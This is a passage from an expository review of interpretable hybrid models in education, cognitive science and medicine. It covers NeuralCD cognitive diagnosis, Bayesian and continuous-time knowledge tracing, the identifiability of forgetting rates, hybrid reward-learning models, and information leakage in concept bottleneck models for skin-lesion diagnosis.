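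In *Disentangling Heterogeneous Knowledge Concept Embedding for Cognitive Diagnosis on Untested Knowledge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how much such values can predict. They trained models on exercises covering some skills and predicted the same students' answers to exercises on other skills. The table gives NeuralCD's AUC on tested skills, on untested skills, and on untested skills after they added links between related skills.

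| Dataset | Tested skills | Untested skills | Untested skills, with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.749 | 0.501 | 0.627 |
| Two high-school maths exams | 0.733 | 0.413 | 0.525 |
| University Java exam | 0.710 | 0.604 | 0.694 |
| University software design exam | 0.669 | 0.577 | 0.604 |
| Junyi | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.701 |

On ASSISTments, NeuralCD's predictions for untested skills were no better than chance. This test is harder than the usual classroom case because no student's training answers covered those skills, so the network also had no evidence about how difficult the exercises on them were. Junyi is a puzzling exception, because masking alone should have caused a large drop there too.

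The links pass information between similar skills, and from prerequisites to the skills that build on them. KaNCD, an extension of NeuralCD, also learns associations between skills to fill such gaps. *Concept-Aware Latent and Explicit Knowledge Integration for Enhanced Cognitive Diagnosis* (2025) found that all the models it compared became less accurate as students' answers covered fewer skills, though its own model declined less. These methods can improve the forecast, but a value for percentages inferred from answers about fractions is based on what is typical of students, and a particular student may understand fractions without ever having heard of percentages.

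A report could at least separate measured values from guesses. *Unified Uncertainty Estimation for Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2024) represents the uncertainty in each mastery estimate with a probability distribution, and *ReliCD* (2024) aims to give a confidence level with every diagnosis. Even a count of the exercises behind each number would help a teacher spot a 0.5 that no exercise has changed.

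### When the Q-matrix is wrong

The constraints also make NeuralCD dependent on the Q-matrix. Wang and colleagues give the example of an equation-solving exercise that experts have labelled only "Equation", although it also requires division. Suppose a student understands equations but can't divide. The mask stops the wrong answers from affecting the student's division value, so training lowers the equations value instead. The weights are still positive and the last steps of the calculation depend only on named quantities, but the teacher will reteach the wrong topic.

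Wang and colleagues tried to fill such gaps with a second network that predicts 20 candidate skills for each exercise from its text. Their method gives the experts' labels priority and learns how relevant the added skills are. AUC on the exam data rose from 0.820 to 0.835. This suggests that the text contains useful information missing from the experts' table, but it doesn't show that each added skill is correct.

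A Q-matrix that improves predictions can differ greatly from the experts' own. In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked language models to link the 26 questions of a thermodynamics test to common misconceptions, such as confusing heat with temperature. They then fitted NeuralCD to about 614 students' responses using each version of these links. The AUC was 0.717 with the experts' Q-matrix and 0.780 with the best one from OpenAI's GPT-5. Yet in a direct comparison, GPT-5's most confident labels included only 41 of the experts' 76 links and added 52 others.

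The experts may have been wrong about some of these. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues note that experts often overlook the difficulties of beginners and disagree with each other about labels. But their results also give a reason to distrust AUC as a measure of label quality. With one version of the instructions, AUC rose for all six language models as the researchers included lower-confidence labels, even though a smaller share of the labels then matched the experts'. Extra links give the network more student values to combine for each question, which may improve the fit regardless of which skills the links name. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues warn that a better fit doesn't establish cognitive validity, and propose that experts review the suggested links.

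Using misconceptions also changes how a teacher must read the values. Because the weights are positive, a higher value always improves the student's predicted performance, so a high value for "confuses heat with temperature" would have to mean that the student does not have this confusion.

Even with a correct Q-matrix, some skills can be impossible to tell apart. If every exercise that needs division also needs equations, a wrong answer doesn't show which skill the student lacks. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) addresses this problem in older models. It offers guidelines for classifying students and a way to estimate the share of students whose mastery of each skill a test can determine. A school could make this kind of estimate for a test before training any network.

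### Different diagnoses for identical answers

NeuralCD can also give different mastery values to two students who answered every question identically. It stores a separate row of numbers for each student, starts each row with random values and updates the rows in random order, so two rows can end up with different numbers but produce the same predictions. On one set of exam data, Li and colleagues compared students with the same responses and found that their NeuralCD diagnoses differed in more than half of the comparisons. That figure doesn't show how many of the differences were large enough for a teacher to notice. *Inductive Cognitive Diagnosis for Fast Student Learning* (2024) describes the same problem and calls it unfair to both students.

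Li and colleagues' remedy, ID-CDM, calculates mastery directly from a student's answers. It codes each question as 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no attempt. The same small network then converts each student's full list of codes into mastery values, so students with identical lists get identical values. The network's weights are positive, so a right answer can never lower an estimate. A second network predicts the answers from the mastery values, using the Q-matrix to mask the skills that a question doesn't need.

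To test the design, Li and colleagues duplicated every student's answers, trained the models on the enlarged data and compared each student's diagnosis with the duplicate's. Their score averages 1 / (1 + distance)² over these pairs, so it equals 1 only if every pair matches exactly. ID-CDM scored 1 on all four datasets, as its design guarantees, and none of the older models did. Starting all of NeuralCD's student values at the same constant reduced the differences but didn't remove them. ID-CDM also had a smaller gap in agreement between training and held-back answers, and predicted answers at least as well as the older models in most comparisons.

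This makes diagnosis fairer, and a school can diagnose a new student without retraining the system. However, the duplicates share one trained network, so the test can't show whether their values would stay the same if the network were retrained. The design also doesn't fix the scale of mastery, and it weakens the tie between answers and skills because the Q-matrix masks only the second network. In the first, every question connects to every skill, so a right answer about geometry can raise a student's estimated mastery of fractions. Estimates are no longer left at an untouched 0.5, but the new values may be guesses from unrelated questions, and the teacher has no simple way to tell.

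### Replacing the layers with curves

Yang and colleagues object that positive weights don't show users how NeuralCD reaches a diagnosis. Their design, KAN2CD, replaces NeuralCD's ordinary layers with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs). An ordinary unit multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and passes the total through a nonlinear function such as the sigmoid. A KAN learns a separate curve for each connection and adds the curves' outputs. A designer can plot the curve for a skill such as fractions and see, for example, whether extra mastery stops helping beyond some point.

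The change had little effect on accuracy. NeuralCD's AUC rose from 0.748 to 0.757 on ASSISTments and fell from 0.807 to 0.804 on Junyi, and the KAN version needed less than half as many parameters. The evidence for interpretability consists of plots. Yang and colleagues point out that the final network for Junyi is easier to read because it keeps only about 8 of 39 connections. But the Junyi data have 39 skills, so if each connection carries one skill, as the inputs to NeuralCD do, the simplified network ignores a student's mastery of about 31 of them. Yang and colleagues report no measure of agreement between mastery and answers, and no test of whether teachers understand the curves.

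They also built a version entirely from KANs, which had a higher AUC than the modified NeuralCD on all four datasets. Its "mastery" values come from a layer that combines information about the student, the exercise and the skills, so the same student can have different mastery values for different exercises. Deep-IRT had the same weakness, which later designs removed.

KANs can also lose NeuralCD's main guarantee. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, note that the curves in a standard KAN can fall as well as rise, and Yang and colleagues describe no constraint to prevent this. A KAN version of NeuralCD could therefore predict that a student would do worse after learning a required skill. Someone who inspects the curves might notice this fault, but positive weights would have prevented it.

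Krasnov and colleagues show that a designer can have both properties. Each of their curves is a weighted sum of fixed bumps, and the curve must rise if each weight is larger than the one before. Each weight is the previous weight plus the exponential of a learned number. Exponentials are always positive, so the weights increase whatever the network learns. On artificial rising functions with four inputs, the monotonic KAN had a median squared error of 0.01, against 105 for the standard KAN, which overfitted badly. On real data such as loan defaults and heart disease, the monotonic KAN was competitive with the best existing monotonic networks. Krasnov and colleagues did not test it on students' answers, and rising curves would not settle the scale of mastery or the accuracy of the Q-matrix.

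## Building equations of learning and forgetting into a network

NeuralCD treats mastery as constant, but other hybrids contain an equation for how knowledge changes from one answer to the next. In some, a neural network estimates the equation's parameters, and in others, a small network replaces one of its terms. The equation lets a person follow at least part of the calculation step by step. But a parameter called "forgetting rate" may reflect something other than forgetting, and the usual checks can miss this.

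### Bayesian knowledge tracing as a network layer

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) works like a recurrent network whose memory is one number, the estimated probability of mastery. *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery* (Khajah, 2024) therefore implements BKT as a layer for PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. BKT's parameters take the place of ordinary weights, so a developer can train the layer the same way as deep knowledge tracing (DKT).

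Khajah calls the original BKT's assumption of no forgetting too restrictive for real data and notes that dropping it improved predictions in earlier work. With a forgetting rate F, the last step of the update becomes

P(L next) = P(L | answer)(1 − F) + (1 − P(L | answer))T.

In the earlier worked example, a correct answer raised the estimate of mastery to 0.75, and a learning rate of 0.15 then raised it to 0.79. If the forgetting rate F is 0.05, the estimate loses 0.75 × 0.05 and gains 0.25 × 0.15. Both are 0.0375, so it stays at 0.75. F applies once per exercise, however long the gap, so the estimate loses no more to forgetting when a student returns after the summer holiday than when one answers a minute later.

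The network form makes it easy to attach other trainable parts, and Khajah added two. One lets BKT's parameters vary with the problem's difficulty and several of the student's abilities. The model infers a new student's abilities as answers arrive. The other part learns which problems belong to the same skill, so experts don't have to supply a Q-matrix. On seven of eight real datasets, the extended models came within 0.04 AUC of the most accurate networks.

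Both additions make BKT harder to interpret. Once BKT's parameters depend on ability, a teacher can no longer explain a prediction from the mastery estimate alone. A skill the model discovers has no name until someone looks at its problems and gives it one. Khajah designed the grouping to suit BKT's assumption that all problems on a skill are equally difficult, so a group could reflect difficulty as much as topic. On simulated data, the model predicted answers accurately but only partly recovered the true skills.

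BKT keeps one advantage for a teacher reviewing a student's past work. It can use later answers to revise its estimate of what the student knew earlier. A single surprising mistake changes this revised estimate less, because the correct answers after it also count as evidence.

### Forgetting in continuous time

To make forgetting depend on elapsed time, Zhou, Bamler and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive, scalable and interpretable knowledge tracing on structured domains*, designed PSI-KT. It gives each student a knowledge value for every skill, and the sigmoid of that value is the chance of a right answer. During a gap between exercises, the value drifts towards a long-term level:

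expected new value = r × old value + (1 − r) × long-term level, where r = e^(−forgetting rate × time).

Suppose a student has a knowledge value of 2.0 for adding fractions, which gives an 88% chance of success, and a long-term level of 0, which gives 50%. With a forgetting rate of 0.1 per day, r is about 0.50 after a week, so the value falls to about 1.0 and the chance of success to 73%. With a rate of 0.3, the chance falls to 56%. A tutor could use this difference to decide which student needs a review first.

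The formula also predicts that a student whose value is below the long-term level will improve during the gap without practising. So the "forgetting rate" is the speed at which a student returns to that level from above or below. The formula has no separate term for what a student gains from an exercise, so the model can reflect any benefit from practice only when later answers raise the estimates.

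The other three traits that describe a student are the long-term level itself, how much the student's knowledge fluctuates, and how far knowledge of prerequisites raises the long-term level for a new skill. The model uses all students' answers to learn a shared map of which skills are prerequisites for which. A neural network estimates a probability distribution for the traits and knowledge values from each student's history, while the equations determine how those values change. BKTransformer divides the work in a similar way.

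Zhou and colleagues trained PSI-KT on ten answers per student and used it to predict the next ten. It predicted 68% of answers correctly on ASSISTments 2012, 63% on ASSISTments 2017 and 83% on Junyi. The best of eight other models reached 67%, 58% and 81%. The advantage disappeared on Junyi once the training data covered more than about 60,000 students. A plausible reason is that a built-in account of memory supplies information that a flexible network has to learn from many students.

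### Replacing one term of a learning equation

Psychologists use a similar equation to describe how people learn from rewards:

new value = old value + rate × (reward − old value).

If someone expects 50 points from an option, receives 70 and has a learning rate of 0.2, the learning equation raises their expectation to 54. The equation is easy to understand but predicts people's choices less well than a neural network does. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, note the complaint that modelling people with a network just replaces one black box with another. Hybrid models can avoid this problem because a researcher can replace one part of the equation at a time with a network and find out which part was wrong.

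Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, did this with 617,871 choices by 862 people. In each block of 150 trials, participants repeatedly chose among four options whose payouts drifted over time. The researchers trained every model on 80% of the participants and tested it on others. Random guessing would predict 25% of choices correctly.

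| Model | What the value update can use | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best classic model | Latest reward and old value, in a fixed equation | 60.6% |
| Network in place of the equation | Latest reward and old value | 60.8% |
| Network with context | Latest reward and the values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Network with memory | Latest reward and a learned memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
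| Plain recurrent network | All past choices and rewards together | 68.3% |

Each hybrid also had a separate part for people's habit of repeating or switching choices, which went through the same changes.

The 60.8% is the most informative figure for anyone who wants to keep the equation. The small network could have learned almost any curve, but it learned a nearly straight one, like the original. The equation's form was therefore about as good as possible for its two inputs, but the equation lacked memory. For example, people were more likely to stay with an option that had given 40 and then 60 points than with one that had given 80 and then 60, as if they expected the rise to continue. A running average gives the second option a higher value because its total is higher.

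The last hybrid improved on the classic model by almost eight percentage points, through memories with no assigned meaning. Eckstein and colleagues inspected the main pattern in the reward memory and named it reward sensitivity, because it controlled how strongly a large payout changed the value. The pattern also predicted how quickly people responded, although the training data contained no response times. This supports the name better than a good fit to the choices would. However, the researchers fitted one model to everybody, and they acknowledge that some of their conclusions may partly reflect differences between people.

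The best place to add flexibility can depend on the task. *Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* reports that the version with context predicted best when humans and other primates had to adapt after the better and worse options switched. Education researchers could test BKT the same way by replacing its learning step with a small network that receives only the current estimate of mastery. If predictions didn't improve, the simple step would be adequate for its inputs, and any remaining error would have to come from information that BKT leaves out.

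### Small networks without a prescribed equation

Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, do not choose an equation in advance. They make it costly for a network to remember anything. The network has five memory variables, each with its own small update network, and random noise interferes with every channel that carries information into or between them. Training can reduce the noise in a channel, but at a price:

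total cost = prediction error + β × cost of the information carried.

If a channel doesn't improve predictions enough to offset its penalty, it fills with noise and stops carrying information. A researcher can then see which variables remain and what changes them.

Miller and colleagues first tested this on artificial agents with known rules. One agent kept a separate running value for the left and right options. The network trained on its choices used only two of its five variables, and each changed only after the matching choice. The method also recovered the rules of a second agent, which tracked the average reward and a preference between the options separately. On data from 20 rats, networks of this kind predicted choices about as well as a standard recurrent network and the best hand-built model.

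But the number of variables that remained depended on β. For one rat, a β of 0.03 left a single variable that mixed reward-seeking with habit, 0.01 left two variables, and 0.003 left three. The count therefore partly reflects how the researcher chose to trade simplicity against accuracy. Miller and colleagues say nothing guarantees that the network's variables match the mechanisms in the brain, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for further experiments.

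Another way to keep a network readable is to make it tiny. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted networks, some with only one to four units, to eight datasets from monkeys, rats, mice and people. Two units were enough for the best predictions of monkeys' choices in one task, and four were enough for mice in a harder one. The best predictions for people required between 5 and 20 units. In every animal dataset, a tiny network predicted better than all the classic models with the same number of changing variables.

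When the network has only one unit, a single graph can show the whole strategy. The horizontal axis shows how strongly the animal currently prefers one option, the vertical axis shows how much that preference changes after the next outcome, and each combination of choice and reward has its own curve. Ji-An and colleagues used these plots to identify patterns missing from the classic models, including learning rates that vary and a habit of repeating choices that depends on the animal's current state.

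These networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials from each animal before they outperformed the classic models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this to 350 in one task by first training a large network on data from all the animals, then training each tiny network to imitate the large network's predictions. A student using a tutoring program would rarely answer even 350 questions on one skill. The students in the ASSISTments 2017 data have long records, but their questions cover about 100 skills.

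*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025) uses language models to write short programs that serve as cognitive models. A program is easier to read than a network, but as with the disentangled networks, good predictions would not prove that people or animals follow the program's steps.

### Parameters that contradict their names

Education researchers had found the same problem in BKT long before they combined it with neural networks. In 2007, Beck and Chang's *Identifiability* compared hypothetical sets of BKT parameters that explained the same performance differently. Students rarely guess under one set, while random guessing accounts for 30% of correct answers under another. Beck and Chang concluded that BKT has no unique best-fitting model.

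Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, proved that the data do determine BKT's parameters under mild conditions, so this was not strictly a problem of identifiability. Their proof uses an existing result about the wider family of models to which BKT belongs. In the earlier example, the two classes have the same average score on every problem, but about 36% of students in the class that begins with more mastery should get both of the first two problems right, compared with about 29% in the class that guesses more. We could therefore tell the classes apart from enough individual answer sequences.

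Doroudi and Brunskill considered the real difficulty to be semantic model degeneracy, meaning that the parameters that fit the data best can contradict the ideas behind the model. They demonstrated this by generating answers from other learning processes and fitting BKT to those answers. Suppose students improve gradually, from a 20% chance of success to 50% and then to 90%. BKT has only two levels of knowledge, so it might combine the first two stages into one "unmastered" state with a guess rate of 35%. That rate could be the best available fit, but much of the "guessing" would be partial understanding.

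A modeller can restrict BKT's parameters to plausible values. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* derives a range in which the model behaves as intended, and the Rori study capped guessing and slipping. Even with such limits, students may learn in a way that BKT cannot represent. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, showed that wrong assumptions about learning can make BKT inequitable between groups of students, and that the simple rule of requiring several correct answers in a row can also be inequitable.

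### Whether a forgetting rate measures forgetting

The most thorough test of a named learning parameter comes from Kostanian and Beklaryan, in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*. They built a model, found what looked like good evidence that its forgetting rates were meaningful, and then refuted that evidence themselves. For each topic, the model calculates

change in mastery = gain × (1 − mastery) − forgetting rate × mastery.

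The gain in mastery depends on how intensely the student is practising the topic and related topics. The equation multiplies this gain by (1 − mastery), so practice helps less as the student approaches full mastery. Forgetting removes a fixed proportion of the current mastery in each unit of time. Another formula, similar to item response theory (IRT), converts mastery and the topic's difficulty into the probability of a correct answer. Training adjusts the parameters, but every prediction has to obey the equation.

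#### Exact recovery under designed practice

Kostanian and Beklaryan proved that for two topics, the right practice schedule makes it possible to determine every parameter. The schedule must include rest periods, when the gain is zero and only forgetting changes mastery. If mastery falls from 0.80 to 0.60 in ten days of rest, the forgetting rate is ln(0.80 / 0.60) / 10, or about 0.029 per day. The schedule must also include periods when the student practises one topic alone at varying intensity. At a single intensity, a weak response to heavy practice looks the same as a strong response to light practice.

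On simulated data that met these conditions, the formulas recovered the parameters to within rounding error. With five topics, training recovered every prerequisite link. But the proof assumes that mastery can be observed continuously and without error, whereas a tutor records only right and wrong answers. In a test with two topics, an error of 0.01 in the observed mastery produced an 18% error in the parameters, and an error of 0.05 made the estimates useless.

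#### An apparent success on real logs

Kostanian and Beklaryan then trained the model on the records of 25,000 Junyi students across 39 topics. The estimated forgetting rates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with topic difficulty, measured as the share of wrong answers. Four controls showed that this correlation is not evidence that the rates are meaningful, even though it seems natural that people forget difficult material faster.

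| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Forgetting rate and difficulty, answers in their original order (same run) | 0.845 |
| Forgetting rate and difficulty, answers shuffled | 0.829 |
| BKT's slip rate and difficulty | 0.795 |
| Forgetting rate and measured forgetting, with real time | 0.49 |
| Forgetting rate and measured forgetting, without real time | 0.504 |

Shuffling each student's answers destroys the order in which learning and forgetting happened, but keeps the number of right and wrong answers on each topic the same. A rate that measured forgetting should no longer correlate with difficulty after shuffling, but the correlation hardly changed. BKT's slip rate, which is not meant to measure forgetting, had almost the same relationship with difficulty.

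For the other two controls, Kostanian and Beklaryan measured forgetting directly by calculating how much accuracy on each topic fell as the gaps between answers grew. The model's rates correlated only moderately with this measure when the model used real elapsed time. Removing the real times made no meaningful difference, so the model had learned nothing about forgetting from them.

#### Why difficulty appears as forgetting

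The explanation follows from the equation. Under steady practice, mastery settles where gains and losses balance:

steady mastery = gain / (gain + forgetting rate).

Suppose the gain is 0.3 on two topics and a student's success rate equals mastery. Students forget nothing, but the second topic is harder, so they get 75% of questions right on the first and 60% on the second. The first result gives a forgetting rate of 0.1, because 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. To match the second with the same gain, the model has to double the forgetting rate to 0.2, because 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.60. Halving the gain to 0.15 and leaving the forgetting rate at 0.1 would also give 60%.

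The model can also raise the topic's difficulty in the formula for answers, much as Deep-IRT can offset a change in ability with a change in difficulty. In a steady state, different divisions between difficulty and forgetting fit the data equally well, so the one the model learns can depend on how training began. A teacher who trusted the 0.2 might schedule extra reviews of the second topic for students who instead need someone to explain it again.

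Kostanian and Beklaryan checked this explanation by giving all 39 topics one shared forgetting rate. AUC on the test data was 0.6553 with either the separate rates or the shared one. The separate rates ranged from 0.031 to 0.085 per exercise, and each topic's rate barely changed when the researchers retrained the model. Neither this consistency nor the accuracy of the predictions was evidence that the differences between topics were real.

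They also replayed the real practice schedule with simulated answers, for which they knew the true forgetting rates. When every topic had the same true rate, the fitted rates still correlated with difficulty at 0.72. When the true rates varied independently of difficulty, the fitted rates correlated with difficulty at 0.69 and with the true rates at only 0.18. The schedule and the model's structure therefore produce most of the original correlation of 0.83, but the replay does not explain the rest.

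Junyi students do forget. Their accuracy fell from 75.1% after gaps of less than an hour to 58.9% after gaps of more than 30 days. But only 2.4% of answers came after a gap of a day or more, so those answers had little influence on training. Adding more students with the same habits would not change that proportion.

#### Whether the controls can detect real forgetting

To check that their control did not simply reject everything, Kostanian and Beklaryan simulated 5,000 students with planned rests and practice at two intensities, then tested whether the model could recover forgetting rates from right and wrong answers. Their first attempt failed because the simulated answers contained almost no information about those rates. Even the true rates predicted answers only 0.0005 AUC better than the same rates assigned to the wrong topics.

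To make the test sensitive, they then chose settings in which forgetting had a larger effect on the answers. After allowing for difficulty, the fitted rates now correlated at 0.40 with the true ones, and the correlation fell to 0.03 when the researchers shuffled the answers. The shuffle can therefore distinguish real recovery from false recovery when forgetting is visible in the data. But in these settings, success depended more steeply on mastery than in the model fitted to Junyi. The recovery was also crude, since the fitted rates ranged only from 0.044 to 0.073, while the true ones ranged from 0.01 to 0.2.

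The equation also lowered accuracy. The model's AUC was 0.682 on ASSISTments 2009, 0.695 on ASSISTments 2015 and 0.607 on ASSISTments 2017, against 0.758, 0.730 and 0.697 for DKT. BKT was also more accurate than the model on two of the three datasets, including 2017, where its AUC was 0.627. Kostanian and Beklaryan defend the model as a way to test whether a dataset can support claims about forgetting. They recommend that anyone who claims a parameter is interpretable should at least shuffle the data and compare the result with a simple baseline, both of which take little effort.

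### Checking estimates against later performance

Zhou and colleagues have stronger evidence for PSI-KT's forgetting rates than a correlation with difficulty. They estimated each student's rate from past answers and used it to predict how performance would change by the next attempt. On the Junyi dataset, the time between attempts alone had no clear relationship with this change. When they multiplied that time by the student's forgetting rate, larger values went with larger drops in performance. This relationship was statistically significant on all three datasets, and they found no significant relationship for any quantity from the other models they tested.

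This supports using the rates to schedule reviews, but the rates may reflect something other than forgetting. PSI-KT's rate is the speed of return to a typical level, so it could also be high for a student who answers erratically and tends to fall back after a lucky success. Shuffling each student's answers while keeping the dates in place would help to distinguish forgetting from erratic answering. If the rates predicted later drops equally well after the shuffle, they would probably not be measuring memory.

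PSI-KT's map of prerequisites gives a more mixed result. The stronger the link between two skills, the more evidence there was that success on one helped students succeed on the other straight afterwards. But the map barely resembled the one drawn by Junyi's experts. Of all the links in either map, about 0.2% appeared in both. The same measure was about 1% when the map was compared with ratings from a crowd of annotators. The other models did worse on both comparisons, but a teacher who looked up a topic's prerequisites in PSI-KT's map would still find few of the ones an expert would name. The links may be useful for choosing the next exercise even if they aren't prerequisites in the usual sense.

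A test that students take outside the tutor is a stricter check on estimated mastery, because it doesn't include the tutor's hints or depend on its choice of exercises. The comparison by Scruggs and colleagues is discouraging on this point, because a very simple baseline beat most models' estimates. PSI-KT's estimates predicted how students would perform on their first attempt at a new skill on all three datasets, but those attempts took place inside the same tutoring systems.

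Better definitions of the skills may matter as much as better equations. Khajah describes a study by Liu and Koedinger (2017) in which students learned more from a BKT tutor after an algorithm had refined the experts' table of skills. That result is about the tutor as a whole, so it doesn't validate any single estimate of mastery. For forgetting rates, Kostanian and Beklaryan propose adding planned rests and periods of isolated practice to a live course. A school that did this could test students before and after a holiday to see whether those with the highest estimated rates forgot the most.

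## Predicting a diagnosis through named clinical findings

Medical hybrids can learn their named quantities from expert labels because clinicians can observe the findings. A dermatologist, for example, can see whether a skin lesion's border is irregular. Most educational designs lack such labels, since a student's mastery of a skill cannot be observed directly. A concept bottleneck model bases its diagnosis on clinical findings, and people can use the labels to check whether each finding is right. But the number the model assigns to a correct finding can still carry other information, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

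### How a concept bottleneck reaches a diagnosis

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older approach that ordinary neural networks had overtaken in accuracy. In the paper's model, an encoder turns the image into one number per finding, and a predictor turns those numbers into a diagnosis. Each training image needs expert labels for the findings and the diagnosis, but a new patient's image needs no labels.

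Suppose the encoder gives a mole 0.9 for an irregular border, 0.8 for an atypical pigment network and 0.1 for a blue-white veil, all of which suggest melanoma. A simple predictor might calculate

P(melanoma) = sigmoid(2 × border + 1.5 × network + 2.5 × veil − 3).

The sum is 0.25, which gives a 56% chance of melanoma. A dermatologist who can see a veil changes its value from 0.1 to 1, and the chance rises to 92%.

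Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the experts' findings, and the predictor learns separately from the experts' findings themselves. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs, including its mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

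diagnosis error + λ × error in the findings.

When λ is small, the network can distort a finding if that improves the diagnosis.

They tested these methods on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. For the knees, the model predicted ten findings, such as bone spurs, and then graded arthritis from 0 to 3. For the birds, it predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and then chose among 200 species.

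| Training | Knees: typical error, in grades | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. Every bottleneck version made more mistakes than the ordinary network on the bird task. One likely reason for the difference is that radiologists use those same knee findings to assign the grade, so the findings contain most of what the grade depends on.

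Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted findings with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two findings cut the error on the knee task from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results once all ten findings were correct, because its predictor had been trained on correct findings. But a joint model with λ set to 0.01 became slightly less accurate after corrections, because its values no longer closely matched the findings they were named after. The simulated corrections contain no mistakes or hesitation, so they don't show how well real clinicians would do.

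### A dermoscopy system built from existing models

Because expert labels for findings are expensive, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2024) built the bottleneck in *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust* from existing models. A vision-language model scores how well a dermoscopic image, a magnified picture of a skin lesion, matches descriptions of findings. The system applies a cut-off to the scores to produce a list of findings, then puts the list in a prompt that asks a language model to choose between melanoma and nevus, a benign mole. A clinician can correct a finding by editing the text.

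The table compares the system with a concept bottleneck that Patrício and colleagues trained in the usual way. Balanced accuracy averages the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that a system recognises, so guessing scores 50%.

| Dataset | Trained bottleneck | Two-step system | Two-step system with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 70.14% | 78.07% | 85.05% |
| Derm7pt | 77.56% | 79.10% | 79.78% |
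| HAM10000 | 70.83% | 76.00% | 75.00% |

The gain on Derm7pt may be close to zero. The trained bottleneck recognised 69.31% of melanomas and 89.50% of nevi in that dataset. These rates average 79.4%, which is higher than the balanced accuracy in the table. The two-step system with examples still missed about a third of the melanomas.

The examples in the last column also weaken the bottleneck. The system finds training images that resemble the new lesion and adds their findings and diagnoses to the prompt. Two lesions with identical findings can therefore get different examples, and so different diagnoses. When a clinician edits the findings, the examples stay the same. The version without examples avoids this problem, because the findings are all the language model receives about the lesion.

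Patrício and colleagues also simulated corrections, using a different vision-language model to predict the findings. Replacing every finding with the experts' labels raised balanced accuracy on HAM10000 from 61% to 80% when a medical language model made the diagnosis. With Mistral, a general-purpose language model, it rose only from 53.5% to 58%, which is little better than guessing even with the right findings. The step from findings to diagnosis needs checking too, but a language model provides no short formula that a clinician could follow.

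### How a correct finding can leak the diagnosis

The cut-off in the two-step system discards the exact score for each finding. Many concept bottlenecks pass that score to the predictor, which makes leakage possible. Leakage occurs when the score carries information into the decision that is not part of the finding.

Suppose two lesions both have an irregular border. The encoder outputs 0.60 for the malignant one and 0.51 for the benign one. With a cut-off of 0.5, both findings are correct, and the clinician sees "irregular border: present" each time. But if the encoder outputs similar values for other malignant and benign lesions, the predictor could learn

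P(melanoma) = sigmoid(40 × border − 22.2).

This gives the first lesion an 86% chance of melanoma and the second a 14% chance. The encoder may have based the difference on the lesion's colour or anything else in the image, but the explanation mentions only the border.

Leakage can also make an accurate correction lead to a wrong diagnosis. If the clinician confirms that the benign lesion has an irregular border by setting that finding's value to 1, the formula gives an almost 100% probability of malignancy.

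Some of these differences are harmless. The lesion with 0.60 may have a more irregular border, and a yes-or-no label can't record the degree. A clinician might well regard the degree of irregularity as part of the finding, but a measure that compares the output with the label will count the difference as leakage.

A model can predict the findings accurately and still have leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Margeloiu and colleagues that examined which parts of an image influenced each predicted concept. The study found that encoders could predict a concept accurately while relying on features that don't belong to it.

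### How researchers measure leakage

Most measures use mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, adopt this formula for each finding:

task leakage = (information the output gives about the diagnosis − information the true finding gives about it) / total uncertainty about the diagnosis.

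Negative results count as zero. If 100 lesions all have irregular borders and half are malignant, the true border finding is the same for every lesion and gives no information about the diagnosis. If the encoder outputs 0.60 for every malignant lesion and 0.51 for every benign one, its output fully determines the diagnosis, and the leakage is 1, the maximum. A similar formula for pairs of findings detects whether the border output contains more information about colour than the natural correlation between border and colour explains.

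The formula compares amounts of information, regardless of what the information is about. An output could lose some information about the border, gain the same amount from the colour and still score zero. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the findings are also accurate.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, test for leakage by leaving some known attributes out of the concept list. They train one classifier to predict an omitted attribute from the true concepts, and a second that also receives the network's concept outputs. If the second does better, the outputs contain information about the omitted attribute that they shouldn't.

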